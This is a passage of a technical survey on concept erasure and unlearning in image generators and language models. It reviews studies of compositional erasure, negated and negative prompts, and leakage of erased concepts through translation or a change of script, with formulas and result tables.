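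Kim and colleagues tested the shared-feature explanation more directly than others have tested the attention explanation. They found that the sets of features SAeUron selected for different objects overlapped, while SAEParate's didn't. They also tested the two changes in SAEParate separately on a smaller object-erasure task. The original autoencoder removed the target in 58.1% of cases. The new loss alone raised this to 83.8%, a more complex encoder alone lowered it to 47.6%, and the two together raised it to 95.6%. Separating the features therefore seems to help, though this experiment tested single objects rather than pairs. SAEParate also needs labelled examples of the concepts it should separate, including 80 prompts for each combination when selecting features for pairs.

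Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concepts Erasing*, take another approach, which they call Domain Manifold Unlearning. To remove a horse in some styles but keep it in others, they maintain a running average $\mu$ of the network's internal features for horses in the styles that should stay. For a new image $x$ with features $f(x)$, both scaled to length 1, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_u(x) = \begin{cases} -\mu^T f(x) & \text{for a horse in a style to keep,} \\ \mu^T f(x) & \text{for a horse in a style to remove.} \end{cases}$$

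Training lowers this loss by moving the features of permitted horses toward the average and those of forbidden horses away from it. Ordinary denoising training on all the permitted images helps preserve the model's other abilities.

In their main test, Xiao and colleagues tried to remove an object from images in six styles, including Van Gogh's, and averaged the results over six objects, including horses. Applying ESD to one style after another removed the object from all the forbidden combinations, but only 11.9% of images in permitted styles still showed it. Domain Manifold Unlearning, applied to all six styles at once, removed the object in 87.1% of forbidden cases, kept it in 89.4% of permitted ones and kept other objects in 85.6%.

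The success rate counts images in which a classifier no longer recognises the object. An image with Van Gogh's brushwork and an unrecognisable animal would count as a success. Xiao and colleagues also note that they tested only the requested combinations and did not check whether the erased ones could be recovered from the model's internal representations.

### Harm that exists only in a combination

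Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, collected 51 pairs of concepts that are acceptable separately but can convey something harmful in the same image. They tested 13 image models with about 20,000 prompts.

Models that followed instructions more accurately produced more of these harmful images. FLUX.1 drew both concepts in more than 99% of images and avoided the harmful meaning in fewer than 2%. Some weaker models looked safer only because they often failed to draw both concepts.

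Erasing either concept would prevent the combination but would also remove many harmless pictures. Erasing only the pair is difficult for the same reason as removing horses in Van Gogh's style, and the harmful meaning may also depend on how the two things relate and on the viewer's culture. Zhang and colleagues found that concept erasure gave only local protection, failing on combinations it hadn't covered, and could damage the model's ability to draw safe concepts. Covering every combination in advance would be difficult, since even 1,000 ordinary concepts form 499,500 pairs.

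## What happens when the prompt says the concept should be absent?

Image models often draw an object that the prompt says should be absent. In one test, five open models drew such objects in 34% to 64% of images, compared with fewer than 5% when the prompt didn't mention them. An erased model might therefore draw its target concept even when the user asks it not to. No published study appears to have measured how often erased models do this.

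### How often unedited models draw what the prompt rules out

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) introduces T2I-NSI, a benchmark of 759,869 prompt pairs. Each pair contains a prompt for an image with a target, such as an ambulance on a rural road, and a negated prompt for an image without that target. The negation can be a word such as "not", a prefix as in "unlit", or an opposite such as "dirty" for "clean". Gautam and colleagues generated images for about 152,000 pairs on each of three open models, using the same starting noise for both prompts in a pair.

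Three automatic probes (CLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, and an object detector) rate from 0 to 1 how confident they are that the target is in an image. The median of the three ratings is $R^+$ for the affirmed prompt and $R^-$ for the negated one. The sensitivity score is the difference,

$$\mathrm{NSI} = R^+ - R^- .$$

The score would be 1 for a model that always draws the target when asked and never draws it when told not to, and 0 for a model on which the negation has no effect. The probes receive only affirmative descriptions, such as "lit lamp" for a prompt about an unlit one, because vision models often misread negation too.

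| Model | Sensitivity score | Target clearly present in both images (%) | Target present, then clearly absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 0.038 | 15.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.031 | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.020 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.093 | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 0.090 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.027 | 19.3 | 0.0 |

The last three models are closed, and Gautam and colleagues tested them on fewer pairs, which a different language model wrote. When they ran the open models on the same prompts as GPT-Image-1.5, the gap grew slightly, to 0.093 against an average of 0.027. Almost no model drew a target only when the prompt ruled it out, so the models were failing to suppress the target, not reversing the instruction.

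The scores are so low partly because of how the probes work. CLIP's ratings mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.63, whatever the image showed, and the detector's average rating hardly differed between the two images. If CLIP stays at 0.6 and the detector at 0.5 while the question-answering model correctly goes from 1 to 0, the median falls only from 0.6 to 0.5, so a complete success scores 0.1. This also explains why most pairs fit neither of the table's last two columns, which require ratings above 0.7 or below 0.3.

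Human judgments, which don't rely on these probes, confirm the failure. Annotators reviewed FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 images for 300 representative pairs and still saw the target in 87.3% of the negated images. They counted 6.2% of pairs as clear successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic score. But many of the targets are properties or relations, such as a covered fish tank that should be uncovered, so the 87.3% doesn't measure how often models draw an object after the word "no".

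*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often image generators draw an object the prompt excludes, using prompts such as one for a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene". The five open models drew the unwanted object in 34% to 64% of images, and the three closed systems did so in at most 12%. The closed systems included GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, so their scores of about 0.09 on T2I-NSI probably understate how well they handle simple absences. Real prompts may be harder, since the rate across all eight systems was 60% on negated prompts that people had written for image generators.

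When Huang and colleagues replaced the object's name with a blank, the object appeared in at most 9% of images from any system, and in fewer than 5% from the open models. The open models therefore drew the horse mainly because the prompt mentioned it. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) had already described cases in which asking a model to leave out an object made the object more likely to appear.

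### Non-red cups

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of negation, in which every named object must appear but must lack some property or relation. An image generated for "a non-red cup" fails if the cup is red or missing. Elfatairy and colleagues generated 211,200 images from the benchmark's 4,800 prompts, using eleven model configurations.

Nine of the eleven did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. For colours, the average success rate fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. For prompts about whether two objects are near each other or far apart, it fell only from 45.8% to 43.2%. For 41.5% of the failed statements across the whole benchmark, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

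A cup in a random colour from the benchmark's ten would satisfy "non-red" 90% of the time. A success rate of 31.3% therefore suggests that mentioning red makes a red cup more likely, even with "non-" in front of it. Elfatairy and colleagues note that a control prompt with no colour would test this properly, but leave it for future work.

Models often draw what a prompt rules out on both benchmarks, but the benchmarks seem to differ on which negations are hardest. On T2I-NSI, open models score lowest on relations, such as "not on the table", while on NegT2IBench, negating the prompt lowers success much more for colours than for distances. This difference comes mostly from how the results are read. If "not" had no effect, a prompt and its negated version would produce the same images, and every image with the right objects would pass exactly one of the two tests. The two success rates could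 then add up to at most 100%. For colours they add up to 116.3%, so the negation must have changed some images. For distances they add up to 89.0%, which is what we would see if "not" had no effect and the model drew the right objects 89% of the time. The small drop for distances therefore doesn't show that models handle those negations well, and it is consistent with the low scores for relations on T2I-NSI.

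### Why the word "no" has so little effect

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, tried to make image models forget a concept by including an instruction in the prompt. Their prompts had the form "Please forget anything about" Van Gogh, followed by a request for a picture of him. The same kind of instruction can change what a language model writes, but the image models still produced pictures of the painter or in his style.

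To find out why, Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the whole prompt and its vector for a plain prompt such as "a photo of" the concept. Deleting the concept's words lowered the similarity by an average of 0.241, while deleting instruction words such as "forget" and "anything" raised it by 0.027. The instruction had moved the vector slightly away from the concept, but a prompt that merely repeated the concept had a comparable similarity, so the small change may come from adding words of any kind.

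The cross-attention layers showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues added up the attention from image regions to the concept's words and averaged it over all sampling steps. Adding the instruction to the prompt lowered this share by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The instruction words received some attention, but this barely reduced the attention to "Van Gogh".

The study is small, with ten concepts and eight images for each concept and type of prompt, and it covers only models with CLIP-style text encoders. The main prompt also contradicts itself. It asks the model to forget Van Gogh and then to draw him, so a picture of Van Gogh follows half of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a few extra examples, which asked for an image that doesn't rely on anything associated with Van Gogh. Stable Diffusion XL still produced his style, but the paper doesn't report how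 often this happened.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image, which don't depend on CLIP alone. They compared prompts that mention an object without asking for it with matched prompts that ask for it. The object's words received 83% to 90% as much attention when the prompt didn't ask for the object as when it did. Words that should have kept the object out, such as "no", received 60% to 76% as much attention as an ordinary word. These averages also include prompts with figures of speech, imagined objects and hidden objects, so they don't measure negation alone.

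Whether a negated concept appears also depends on the rest of the prompt. *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of Stable Diffusion, reports a detector score for glasses of 0.819 with "a man without glasses" and only 0.122 with "a face without glasses". The prompt "a man" often produces glasses by itself. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data, in which many pictures of men show glasses that the captions don't mention.

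Li and colleagues also found that the word "glasses" affects more than its own vector. Stable Diffusion fills the unused places in a prompt with end-of-text markers, whose vectors carry information about the whole prompt. Setting only the "glasses" vector or only the marker vectors to zero left the glasses in the picture. The glasses disappeared only when Li and colleagues set both to zero.

### Negated prompts and negative prompts

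A negative prompt, which the user enters separately, should name the unwanted thing without any "no". The sampler puts it in the place of the empty prompt in the formula for classifier-free guidance. With $c_p$ for the main prompt and $c_n$ for the negative one, *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) gives the rule, written here with $\alpha$ for the strength of guidance, as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_n, t) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_n, t)\bigr).$$

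The sampler applies the minus sign, so the text encoder only has to represent what a car is. With a negated prompt, the encoder and the denoising network would have to derive the absence of cars from the word "no".

Suppose that higher values in one coordinate move the picture toward cars. The network predicts 2 for an empty prompt, 2.4 for "a street" (because streets often contain cars) and 3 for "cars". With $\alpha = 7.5$ and no negative prompt, "a street" gives

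$$2 + 7.5 \times (2.4 - 2) = 5 .$$

With "cars" as the negative prompt, it gives

$$3 + 7.5 \times (2.4 - 3) = -1.5 ,$$

which steers the picture away from cars. Now suppose the user writes "a street with no cars" and leaves the negative prompt empty. If "no" has little effect, the network might predict 2.9, and the guided value is $2 + 7.5 \times 0.9 = 8.75$. The picture moves further toward cars than it would have if the user had never mentioned them.

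Using both methods at once largely cancels the negative prompt's effect. The two predictions are then 2.9 and 3, so the guided value is $3 + 7.5 \times (2.9 - 3) = 2.25$, close to the value for an empty prompt. *Differential Vector Erasure* describes this cancellation for short main prompts that name the same concept as the negative prompt. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows examples from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 in which a pink elephant still appears. The main prompt describes food and adds that a pink elephant "cannot be seen anywhere", and the negative prompt is "a pink elephant". These are selected failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

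Li and colleagues measured how negative prompts affect images generated from ordinary captions. For captions with cars, a negative prompt lowered the detector's score from 0.664 to 0.513, while images from a model with cars erased by ESD scored 0.222. The negative prompt worked much better for a mixture of objects, lowering the score from 0.451 to 0.141.

The effect of a negative prompt also depends on when it is applied. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) reports that a negative prompt can first strengthen the unwanted object in the prediction for the main prompt, before the subtraction cancels it. If the sampler drops the negative prompt after a few steps, the object can appear because nothing cancels it any more. That experiment used only five pairs of prompts.

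### What should happen in an erased model?

Researchers usually test concept erasure by prompting the model for the erased concept. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, generates 200 images with each edited model from the prompt "a photo of the [erased class]". Such a test doesn't show what the model generates when the prompt says the class should be absent.

The closest published comparison is by Park, Singh and colleagues (2026), whose *Negation without Confusion* is mainly about a repair for negated prompts. They compared the repair with erasure methods on prompts such as "a garden not in the style of Monet". For Van Gogh, CLIP similarity to a description that included the concept was 0.743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.654 after erasure with MACE. For FLUX.1 it was 0.732 unedited, 0.735 after ESD and 0.742 after UCE, so those two edits seem to have made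 no difference. But Park and colleagues report no results for prompts that ask for the style, and they don't say clearly which prompts the erased models received. Several rows also list identical values for two different similarity measures, so the table may contain errors.

Without a direct test, the mechanism suggests what to expect. The following predictions are inferences from results on other prompts.

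The prompt "a street with no cars" still contains the erased concept's name, so an edit tied to that name should affect the picture. After ESD, for example, guidance with the name pushes the picture away from the concept. If "no" hardly changes the model's prediction, "no cars" should have the same effect, and the street should contain fewer cars than it would without the edit. The edited model would then seem to have followed the negation, although the edit caused the reduction in cars.

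As with blended prompts, the edit may work less reliably on a negated prompt than on the name alone, because the extra words change the vectors it receives. In older versions of Stable Diffusion, the concept might also return through the end markers, because they hold copies of the name's meaning, and an edit that changed only the response to the name's own vector would leave those copies in place. This second problem should be smaller in newer transformer-based generators, where Park and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.024 between the prompt's vectors and the padding after them, compared with 0.403 in the older design.

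A negated description such as "a street with no four-wheeled vehicles parked at the kerb" could escape the edit more easily because it doesn't contain the word "car". If "no" has little effect, negated descriptions should leak the concept about as much as affirmative ones do.

### The four-cell experiment

A tester could check these predictions by giving an affirmed prompt and a negated prompt to both an unedited model and one with the concept erased, using the same starting noise. A horse in a bathroom would be a better test than cars in a street, because cars appear in streets whether or not the prompt mentions them. The occurrence rates below are invented to show how the comparison works.

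| Model | "A bathroom with a horse" | "A bathroom with no horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 60% |
| Erased | 9% | 18% |
| Relative leakage | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The edit removed nine tenths of the horses when the prompt asked for one, but only seven tenths when the prompt ruled them out. In this example, the negated wording partly escapes the edit, which the fall from 60% to 18% on negated prompts would not show on its own. If the erased model drew horses in only 6% of the negated images, relative leakage would be 0.10 for both prompts, and the edit would be acting on the name equally well in both. With 200 images in each cell, the standard error of the 18% would be about 2.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 6%.

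Adding the prompt "a bathroom" would show how often horses appear when the prompt doesn't mention them, as Huang and colleagues' blank does. Repeating all four cells with a description, such as "a large hoofed animal with a mane", would test whether negated descriptions get past the erasure more often than negated names. The test should also use an unedited model that often draws what a prompt rules out, because too low a baseline would make the ratio unreliable.

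### Repairs for negation

The simplest fix is to remove the unwanted word before the prompt reaches the image model. Many commercial systems already use a language model to rewrite prompts, and Huang and colleagues tested two such rewriters on the five open models. Ideogram's rewriter tends to drop the unwanted object from the prompt, and it lowered the rate on negated prompts to 11% or less. Qwen-Image's rewriter tends to state that the object is absent, and with Qwen-Image itself this raised the rate from 64% to 81%.

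Park and colleagues' method, called DeRO, changes the prompt's vectors instead. For "a bakery with no bread", a language model writes one set of prompts about bakeries full of bread and another about clean, empty shop interiors that never mention bread. DeRO computes the average vector of each set, $\mu_B$ for the bread and $\mu_S$ for the empty shop, and the main direction in which each set varies. It then projects the original prompt's vector onto these directions in two different orders and adds the results. Multiplying out the steps in the published algorithm gives

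$$\hat{x} = 2\mu_S - \mu_B + \text{terms along the two main directions}.$$

The first part equals $\mu_B + 2(\mu_S - \mu_B)$, which is the negative-prompt formula with a strength of 2, applied to text vectors instead of noise predictions. The original wording, including "no bread", affects the result only through the remaining terms.

Park and colleagues tested DeRO on 480 negated prompts and scored the images with TIFA, which is based on a vision-language model's answers to questions about each image. DeRO raised the average score from 0.460 to 0.595 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.661 to 0.842 on FLUX.1. Normalized Attention Guidance, an existing method that works on the attention layers, reached 0.826 on FLUX.1, so DeRO's advantage there is small. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the wording of the negation made a large difference. DeRO raised the score from 0.166 to 0.458 for "without" and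 from 0.722 to 0.812 for "no".

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, start from the observation that "not a cat" covers dogs, apples and everything else that isn't a cat, so no single point in CLIP's space can represent it well. They treat "A but not N" as a region that is close to the vector for A, $e_a$, and outside a neighbourhood of the vector for N, $e_n$. The method then uses the direction through the middle of that region:

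$$\hat{d} = \frac{\sin(\alpha + \theta/2)\, e_a - \sin(\alpha - \theta/2)\, e_n}{\sin\theta} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors and $\alpha$ is here the angular radius of each neighbourhood. If $\theta$ is 30° and the neighbourhood includes every vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, $\alpha$ is about 26° and $\hat{d}$ is roughly $1.31\,e_a - 0.38\,e_n$. This is again a subtraction, after a language model has split the prompt into what should appear and what shouldn't.

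With SpaceVLM, the share of images that included the wanted content and omitted the unwanted content rose from 27.3% to 59.7% on 107 negated prompts. The image generator was GALIP, which is not a diffusion model and takes a single vector for the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion takes a vector for every token, and Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues leave extending SpaceVLM to per-token vectors for future work.

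An improvement to the text encoder doesn't always carry over from one kind of generator to another. Replacing ordinary CLIP with NegationCLIP, a version with extra training on negated captions, raised GALIP's accuracy on the same 107 prompts from 27.3% to 44.5%. When Elfatairy and colleagues put NegationCLIP into Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on single negated statements rose only from 44.1% to 44.3%. The two Stable Diffusion runs used different guidance strengths, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a text encoder that distinguishes "red" from "not red" may not help much if the denoising network hasn't learnt to respond to the difference.

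## Does it return when the prompt is in another language?

Translating a prompt usually doesn't bring an erased concept back, judging by a large image-generation test in five European languages. After a UCE edit, for example, the target appeared 39% as often as in the unedited model on English prompts and 24% as often on translated ones. But most concepts in that test have proper names that stay the same in translation, and the generator handles languages other than English poorly. On a generator that handles Chinese, after an edit trained only in English, cats appeared in 52% of images from new wordings, half of them Chinese. Researchers have compared many more languages on language models, where removing a fact in one language often leaves it available in others.

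### Thirty-three concepts in five languages

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB), from Moon and colleagues, covers ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. It compares seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, six of which appeared in earlier sections. The seventh, Selective Amnesia, borrows techniques from continual learning, in which a network learns new things without forgetting old ones.

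Moon and colleagues randomly picked 1,000 of their English prompts for each concept and had a language model translate them into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. They tested each method on the resulting 165,000 translations.

A face recogniser checked the celebrities, a classifier of inappropriate images checked the unsafe content, and a vision-language model checked styles and characters. The accuracies given earlier for the vision-language model are the shares of genuine examples it found. Its false alarm rates were 4.7% for styles and 1.5% for characters. The unedited model generates three reference images from the same prompt, and the vision-language model rejects the comparison if none of them shows the concept. If the reference images for a translated prompt also came from the translation, poor handling of that language would lower the measured rate for every model,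 edited or not.

The table gives occurrence rates averaged over the four kinds of concept, followed by relative leakage.

| Model | English (%) | Translated (%) | Leakage, English | Leakage, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.9 | 48.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8 | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Ablating Concepts | 30.1 | 19.8 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| ESD | 14.3 | 6.9 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
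| UCE | 25.0 | 11.6 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3 | 8.0 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Receler | 8.6 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| MACE | 14.8 | 12.2 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The erased concept appeared less often in translation after every edit, but it also appeared less often in the unedited model. A low rate may show only that the model handles the language badly. Suppose the model makes sense of a share $u$ of the translated prompts. On those, the unedited model draws the concept at a rate $b$, and the erased model at a rate $rb$. Relative leakage is then

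$$\frac{u\,r\,b}{u\,b} = r ,$$

whatever the value of $u$. Poor understanding lowers both raw rates but, by itself, leaves the ratio where it was in English.

The ratio still fell for six of the seven methods. A breakdown by kind of concept explains much of the fall for UCE. The first two numeric columns are the unedited model's occurrence rates in percent, and the rest are relative leakage.

| Kind of concept | Unedited, English | Unedited, translated | Ablating Concepts, English | Ablating Concepts, translated | ESD, English | ESD, translated | UCE, English | UCE, translated |
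|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8 | 68.6 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Artists' styles | 63.8 | 43.8 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Characters | 68.3 | 51.0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Unsafe content | 64.7 | 32.2 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

When prompts were translated, the unedited model drew more celebrities and fewer of the other concepts. UCE hardly ever leaks celebrities, so their larger share of the baseline lowers its overall ratio. If UCE's leakage for each kind of concept had stayed at its English level, the ratio would still have dropped from 0.39 to 0.29. Only the further drop to 0.24 reflects edits that held better in translation.

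The unexpected rise for celebrities in the unedited model probably occurs because its images still reflect the name in the prompt but leave out much of the scene described around it. The result would be a plain portrait, which is easier for a face recogniser to identify than a figure on a crowded street.

Some of the smallest rates could consist entirely of false alarms. For translated styles, ESD's rate was 3.1% and Receler's was 1.2%, both lower than the false alarm rate that Moon and colleagues measured for their detector.

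### Names that stay the same

Translation leaves names like "Van Gogh" and "Pikachu" unchanged, so most of the translated prompts in the HUB benchmark probably still contain the exact name that the edit targeted. For these concepts, the benchmark is closer to testing whether the edit withstands rewording than whether it blocks a foreign name.

Mickey Mouse may be an exception, because Italians call him Topolino. The unedited model drew him in 34% of images from Italian prompts, compared with 63% to 78% in the other four languages. Relative leakage hardly changed. For UCE it was about 0.01 in all five languages, and for Ablating Concepts it was 0.62 in Italian and between 0.56 and 0.66 elsewhere. So if the translator wrote "Topolino", the name seems to have failed to produce him in both the edited and unedited models. The Italian images that showed him may have come from prompts in which the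 translator kept the English name.

HUB leaves out ordinary objects, which Moon and colleagues consider too general to be realistic targets for erasure. Yet these are the concepts whose names change in translation, such as "horse", which becomes "caballo", "cheval" or "Pferd".

"Caballo" could bring back an erased horse only if the text encoder's vector for the word is good enough to produce a horse in the unedited model, yet different enough from the vector for "horse" that the edit misses much of it. In the earlier two-dimensional example of UCE, a description at $(0.6, 0.8)$ was different enough, and a foreign word could lie in the same place. If the encoder has learnt hardly any Spanish, "caballo" won't produce a horse even before the edit. If it gives both words the same vector, the edit applies equally to both. The risk should therefore be highest for languages that an encoder has learnt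 only partly. HUB can't test this with horses, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be too weak in other languages to be a good test.

### Celebrities and unsafe content

Ablating Concepts, which mapped celebrities' names to broader phrases such as "middle aged man", did worse on celebrities when the prompts were translated. The rate rose from 2.2% in English to 12.8%. Taylor Swift (2.1% to 44.4%) and Tom Cruise (0.5% to 37.5%) account for three quarters of the rise. The average for the other eight names rose from 2.5% to 5.7%.

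A faulty translation can't easily explain this, because both rates were between 33% and 49% in all five languages, and the names presumably didn't change. The edit seems to work on the name in an English sentence but often fail on the same name in a foreign one, perhaps because the preceding words change the name's vector, as they may in blended prompts. It is unclear why translation affected two names so much more than the others. Moon and colleagues trained a separate model for each celebrity, so those two edits may have generalised badly.

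MACE is the only method whose overall ratio rose, and part of the rise seems to come from a copying error. For French, German and Italian, the published rates for MACE on characters are identical to its rates on styles. The two sets of rates differ in Spanish and Portuguese, where its relative leakage on characters was 0.07 and 0.06, about the same as the 0.07 in English.

MACE had almost no measurable effect on unsafe content when prompts were translated. Its rate was 35.4%, compared with 32.2% for the unedited model. The benchmark's separate figures for the three kinds of unsafe content average 37.7% for the unedited model, which would put MACE slightly below it. Relative leakage (MACE's rate divided by the unedited model's) is 1.10 by the main figures and 0.94 by the detailed ones, compared with 0.53 in English.

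One explanation is that MACE's edit targeted lists of English words, and translation replaced those words. Another is that MACE's pictures were damaged enough to trigger the classifier regardless of the prompt. That would explain why its rate was nearly the same in English (34.4%) and in translation (35.4%), while every other model's rate fell by at least half. MACE's pictures also matched ordinary captions worse than those of any other model in the benchmark. Looking at a sample of the flagged images would show which explanation is right.

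### A generator that handles Chinese

Zheng and colleagues ran a smaller test on Z-Image, a flow-matching generator that accepts prompts in English and Chinese. They used 1,000 English training prompts to erase "cat", with "dog" as its replacement. They then tested 100 prompts built on the training templates, such as "a photo of a cat"; 100 English sentences with a different structure, such as "I spotted a cat near a window"; and 100 short prompts written directly in Chinese. A vision-language model checked whether each image contained a cat.

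| Model | Trained wordings (%) | New wordings, half Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Z-Image | 100 | 100 |
| ESD-style edit | 14 | 52 |
| Differential Vector Erasure | 20 | 16 |
| OPSD-Erase | 0 | 0.5 |

This experiment avoids two weaknesses of HUB. The unedited model drew a cat for every prompt, so a low rate can't be due to poor Chinese, and the Chinese prompts replace the English noun with a different word.

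For the ESD-style edit, the rise from 14% to 52% is far too large to be chance with 100 and 200 prompts. But Zheng and colleagues don't report the English and Chinese halves separately, in the main results or in the appendix that describes the prompts. If $e$ and $c$ are the rates for the two halves, all that the published figure gives is

$$\frac{e + c}{2} = 0.52 .$$

The rise can't be attributed to translation alone, because the result fits very different leak rates for the Chinese prompts. Their rate would be 90% if the new English wordings leaked as rarely as the trained ones, at 14%, but only 4% if the new English wordings always leaked.

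A parallel test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which doesn't support Chinese, used only new English wordings. The rate went from 54% to 38% for UCE, from 39% to 38% for SPM, and from 8% to 1% for Ablating Concepts, so the new wordings didn't raise it for any of the three edits. This suggests that Chinese is the more likely cause on Z-Image, but the evidence is weak because the generator was different and the test didn't include ESD.

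Even without the missing split, at most one of the 100 Chinese prompts can have produced a cat with OPSD-Erase, because a rate of 0.5% is one cat in 200 images if each prompt produced one image. The method trains on the intermediate images that the edited model itself produces, and it had used no Chinese, so an edit made entirely in English can hold in Chinese, at least for one animal with a chosen replacement. Differential Vector Erasure, which needs no training, also shows no sign of getting worse, since the difference between 20% and 16% could be due to chance.

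### Forgetting in 174 languages

Unlearning in language models usually means training a model to stop giving certain answers. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison of languages. Its benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, using 18 scripts. Of these combinations, 101 are low-resource, meaning that little text exists to train on. Much of the benchmark consists of questions about invented authors, who could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data.

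The researchers taught these facts to models from three families, each model in one of 27 languages. They then trained each model to forget some of the facts in that language and tested it in the others. For every model, they also trained a control on everything except the facts to be forgotten. Tests on image generators lack such a control (see the section on latent knowledge).

The control allows a more exact measure than relative leakage. With $p$ for the average probability that a model assigns to the right answer, the remaining access is

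$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{control}}}{p_{\text{taught}} - p_{\text{control}}} .$$

Suppose a model that learnt the facts gives the right answers a probability of 0.8, the control 0.1 and the unlearned model 0.45. Then $R$ is $0.35/0.7 = 0.5$, so half of what the model had learnt is still available. Relative leakage is the same ratio with the control's rate set to zero, so it counts every correct picture as retained knowledge.

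To compare methods fairly, Skow and colleagues stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of the facts in the language used for unlearning. The table gives the share removed, $1 - R$, in percent. The last column shows how many of the other languages reached 90%.

| Method | Same language | Only the question changes language | Question and answer change language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
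|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 |

SimNPO trains the model to avoid its old answers, GradDiff reverses ordinary training on the facts to be forgotten, and RMU disturbs the model's internal activations for those facts. A value above 100% means the right answer became less likely than in a model that never learnt it, so GradDiff's 110.5% indicates excessive suppression rather than clean removal. RMU did worst across languages, and its models kept 75% of their access to the facts in the language where most survived. The languages in which unlearning was least effective were mostly low-resource, but they regularly included Russian and Chinese.

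As with HUB, much of the knowledge never transferred to other languages. Teaching the facts raised the average probability of the right answer by 0.82 in the language they were taught in, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. By the researchers' threshold, the facts were accessible enough in about half of the other languages for a test of forgetting to make sense.

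Changing only the script of a question can be enough to bring a fact back. In one example, Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions spelled in Latin letters to make a model forget an author's genre. The probability of the right answer to that question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but when the same question was in its usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. They conclude that these methods suppress particular forms of a question more than the fact behind it.

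Unlearning in every language would leave fewer gaps, but in their experiments it also did more damage to other facts and to the models' multilingual abilities. Their alternative, COVER, chooses a few languages to unlearn in. Using harmless sentences, it measures how much closer the model's activations for a sentence in language $s$ are to its translation in language $t$ than to the nearest unrelated sentence. Call that margin $M_{s\to t}$. In the simplest version, the method picks the set $S$ with the highest average of

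$$\max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

over all languages $t$ outside the set, so that each of them has at least one close relative inside it. The full version also learns from the results of earlier unlearning runs. With three languages out of six, COVER left 8% to 27% less access in the other three than an average choice did. It was far from complete. In a test of written answers across six languages, the models still gave away the whole fact about a quarter of the time.

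### Shared concepts behind separate languages

In a smaller study, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models for the reason. They translated the same kind of questions about fictional authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. German shares both its script and its language family with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They taught a model the facts in one language, trained it to answer "I don't know" in the same or another language, and then asked the questions again.

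The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's score out of 100 when the question is in the language the model learnt the facts in.

| Learnt in | Before unlearning | Unlearnt in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
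| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Unlearning worked well in the language in which the model had learnt the material, but poorly in almost every other language. Unlearning in English was a partial exception. It removed about half of what the model had learnt in German or Turkish, but none of what it had learnt in Chinese. The paper relates the pattern to shared scripts and language families. In these figures the script seems to matter more, since unlearning in English affected Turkish, which also uses the Latin script, more than Russian, which is in the same language family as English.

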